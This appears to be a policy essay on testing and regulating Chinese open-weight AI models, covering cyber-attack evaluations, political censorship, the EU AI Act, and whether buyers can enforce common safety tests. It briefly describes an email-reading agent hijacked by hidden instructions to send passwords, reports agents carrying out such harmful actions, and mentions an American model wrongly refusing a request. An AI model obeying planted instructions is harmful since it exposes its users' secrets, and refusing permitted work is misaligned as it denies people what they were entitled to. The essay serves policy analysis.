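The Next Web reported in October that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain it would otherwise have made, or about a quarter on the logarithmic odds scale that CAISI uses. Most of the improvement in hacking skill survived, probably because a model that is good at programming can work out much of the rest.

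A British test in December supports this reading. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new simulated networks, whose defences included real-time antivirus software. On one, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to be meaningful. Neither completed the attack on the hardest network. Kimi refused no tasks and needed no jailbreak. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to selected partners, whereas anyone can download Kimi.

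#### Chinese replies

Chinese developers have answered American criticism mainly on grounds other than the safeguard scores. Z.AI argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source programmers and small security teams, not only to customers of a few closed-model companies. The Hugging Face case supports that argument. Z.AI had rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, while CAISI placed it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that no developer could have trained on. Z.AI published no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2.

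Moonshot's dispute with Washington is about intellectual property. American officials accused the company of training Kimi K3 on answers from Fable 5, and Moonshot denied the accusation. Just Security cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks the dates make it unlikely that Fable 5 contributed significantly to Kimi K3.

### Is political censorship a safety problem?

American testers have sometimes counted political content among a model's risks. In 2025 CAISI put 190 questions about Chinese history and politics to DeepSeek models. According to iHLS, a security news site, the answers consistently followed the Chinese Communist Party's line in English and Chinese. CAISI later described Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as "highly censored in Chinese". But the July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 has no section on political content, and the joint test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking.

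The case for counting it starts from CAISI's instructions to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. A school that adopts a model for history lessons has good reason to care whether the model will discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The influence may also be hard to notice, because a user who gets a smooth but incomplete answer does not see what is missing.

The case against judging political content and safety together is that censorship and help with a cyberattack are different harms with different remedies. Just Security's proposed tests cover cyber-security, biological weapons and loss of human control, but not political content. China requires every public AI service to pass a political content check before launch. A country that refuses models for their political answers would be adopting part of that approach, though for the opposite purpose. Mixing the two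 questions would also let Chinese developers dismiss a serious finding about hacking as political.

Publishing separate results would let each buyer decide which ones matter to it. A public broadcaster would have to consider the score on Chinese history, which a water company that uses a model to schedule repairs could ignore. Buyers who need other languages would still have to run their own tests, because CAISI's English and Chinese results do not show how a DeepSeek model answers in Swahili, for example.

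### Conditions in law and public contracts

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes the most developed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025, every developer that offers such a model in the EU has had to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, test the models against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

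The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft export rules, so the largest Chinese models are probably well above the EU's. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, which Singapore's SEA-LION and Uganda's Sunflower both build on, took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just below the EU threshold.

Companies that adapt a model rarely take on the developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines treat them as a new developer only if their own training used more than a third of the original computation. For that Qwen model, a third is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training it further on 100 billion tokens, as AI Singapore did, takes

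6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.9 × 10²² operations,

which is less than a hundredth of the limit. A European hospital that adapts Qwen in this way would therefore depend on whatever testing Alibaba had done, plus any rules for medical software.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Z.AI, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025, €15 million would be about a sixth of a year's sales, enough to matter to a company with European customers. Tran points out a weakness in the Act, which lets officials demand confidential information only when "strictly necessary" but does not define the phrase.

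The United States has chosen voluntary cooperation. Under a White House framework, companies can submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework does not restrict open models after release, and that the administration has not settled its policy on Chinese open models. The government does more as a buyer, since CAISI has agreed to help evaluate AI systems when federal agencies purchase them, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it.

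### Standards from organisations

National AI safety institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published key practices and open questions for evaluating AI systems. Neither membership nor these publications require members to test models or keep dangerous ones off their markets.

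The network's members have so far done more through their own tests than through common rules. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together. On 30 October Japan's institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3, which found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Governments that distrust American motives can compare the two results.

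WAICO had not yet begun physical operations in November 2026 and has had little time to write standards. The 5,000 training places that Xi promised could spread Chinese methods of testing and regulating AI before WAICO adopts any formal rules. Kenya belongs to both bodies, so it could compare their methods and choose between them.

### Does rivalry lower the conditions?

One argument is that competition for customers weakens safety. If a closed American model refuses a task and an open Chinese one does it, the customer switches, and the American company has a reason to relax its restrictions. Nuclear exporters faced this problem until they agreed on common guidelines in the 1970s.

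Some of the evidence fits this view. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model because an American one had wrongly refused a request. Washington has left open models out of its framework partly because it wants to compete. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than it fears Chinese models.

But Chinese developers took more precautions during 2026, as competition grew. Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot removed data even though this reduced performance somewhat. These steps may have been a response to the American and British tests, the threat of bans abroad or pressure from Beijing, and their timing fits all three.

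Competition seems to affect two kinds of safeguard differently. The first protects the customer. For example, an AI agent that reads email may come across hidden instructions to send the company's passwords to a stranger. According to iHLS, CAISI found in 2025 that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to carry out harmful actions of this kind. In 2026 GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly known attack that CAISI tried, although attacks designed specifically for it were more successful. The models come from different companies, so this doesn't prove a trend, but businesses have good reason to pay for an agent that strangers cannot hijack.

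The second kind of safeguard protects people other than the customer. When a model refuses to build an exploit, the people the attacker would have harmed benefit, while the customer may notice only the inconvenience. GLM-5.2 did well on the first kind but never refused the exploit-building tasks that test the second. The argument that rivalry lowers safety is therefore most convincing for harms to outsiders, such as hacking and biological weapons. Customers will not demand enough safeguards against these harms unless their governments do.

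### Can buyers raise the conditions?

The other argument is that buyers can demand tests, as Finland demanded containment for its Soviet reactors at Loviisa. Just Security proposes that the United States apply the same safety tests to all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, American or Chinese, and admit only those that pass. Regulators could later withdraw a model if they found a new flaw. It also suggests that a neutral international agency might eventually do the testing. Such a rule is harder to dismiss as protectionism than a ban on Chinese models.

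Tran compares overseeing opaque models to overseeing medicines. Regulators have long approved drugs without fully knowing how they work, relying on trials, staged approval and monitoring after a drug goes on sale.

Whether a developer would submit to the tests depends on what it would lose by refusing. It will accept a condition if

C < L₁ + L₂ + … ,

where C is the cost of meeting the condition and each L is the profit it would lose in one country that insists on it. Suppose a safety test costs $5 million and a Chinese developer earns $2 million a year in each of five countries. None of the five can impose the test alone. If all five demand the same one, refusing would cost the developer $10 million, and it should agree. If each designs its own test, C rises with every country and the advantage of acting together disappears.

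L is close to zero for free downloads, so a country has the most influence over companies that also want to sell it cloud contracts or paid services.

Timing also limits what buyers can do. The British and American test results on Kimi K3 appeared four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights. A bad result could have warned hospitals and banks, but no third country could have postponed the release. Tests done after a release still help buyers decide whether to use the model.

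Few buyers have both a large market and the skill to test the strongest models. The ratings below are inferences from the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Buyer | Market weight | Testing skill |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | High: legal duties, and public purchases of about €2 trillion a year | Moderate |
| Britain | Moderate | High: UK AISI tests leading models from both countries |
| Japan | Moderate | High: tested GLM-5.3 itself |
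| India | High: second-largest market for OpenAI and Anthropic | Less proven |
| Singapore | Low | High for regional languages and certification |
| Uganda | Low | Moderate for local languages, low for cyber and biology |

The EU is the only one on the list that already has binding duties for powerful models, and Britain and Japan have the testers it would need to check those models. An agreement to recognise one another's test results would combine the EU's rules with British and Japanese testing, and other governments could require the same results in their own contracts at little cost. This would especially suit smaller countries. A health ministry in Kampala that cannot hire a team to repeat the tests can still ask a supplier for a British or Japanese report. The ministry would still have to check the model's answers in Luganda itself, since no foreign institute is likely to do so.

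India would add the most commercial weight to such a group. Its membership would also make it harder to portray the tests as a Western project, which matters if Chinese developers are to accept them.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Public opinion gives some support to tests that come from neither superpower. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed 25 countries, including middle-income ones such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

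These medians mix rich and middle-income countries, and several of the rich ones are EU members, which probably raises the EU's score. For these buyers, people's trust in their own government is more informative. It was 89 percent in India and 74 percent in Indonesia, against a median of 55 percent. A safety requirement that India or Indonesia adopts as its own should therefore meet less public resistance than one that visibly comes from the United States, China or even the EU. But most respondents have probably never seen a model evaluation, and their trust may reflect their general feelings about their government more than its ability to test AI.
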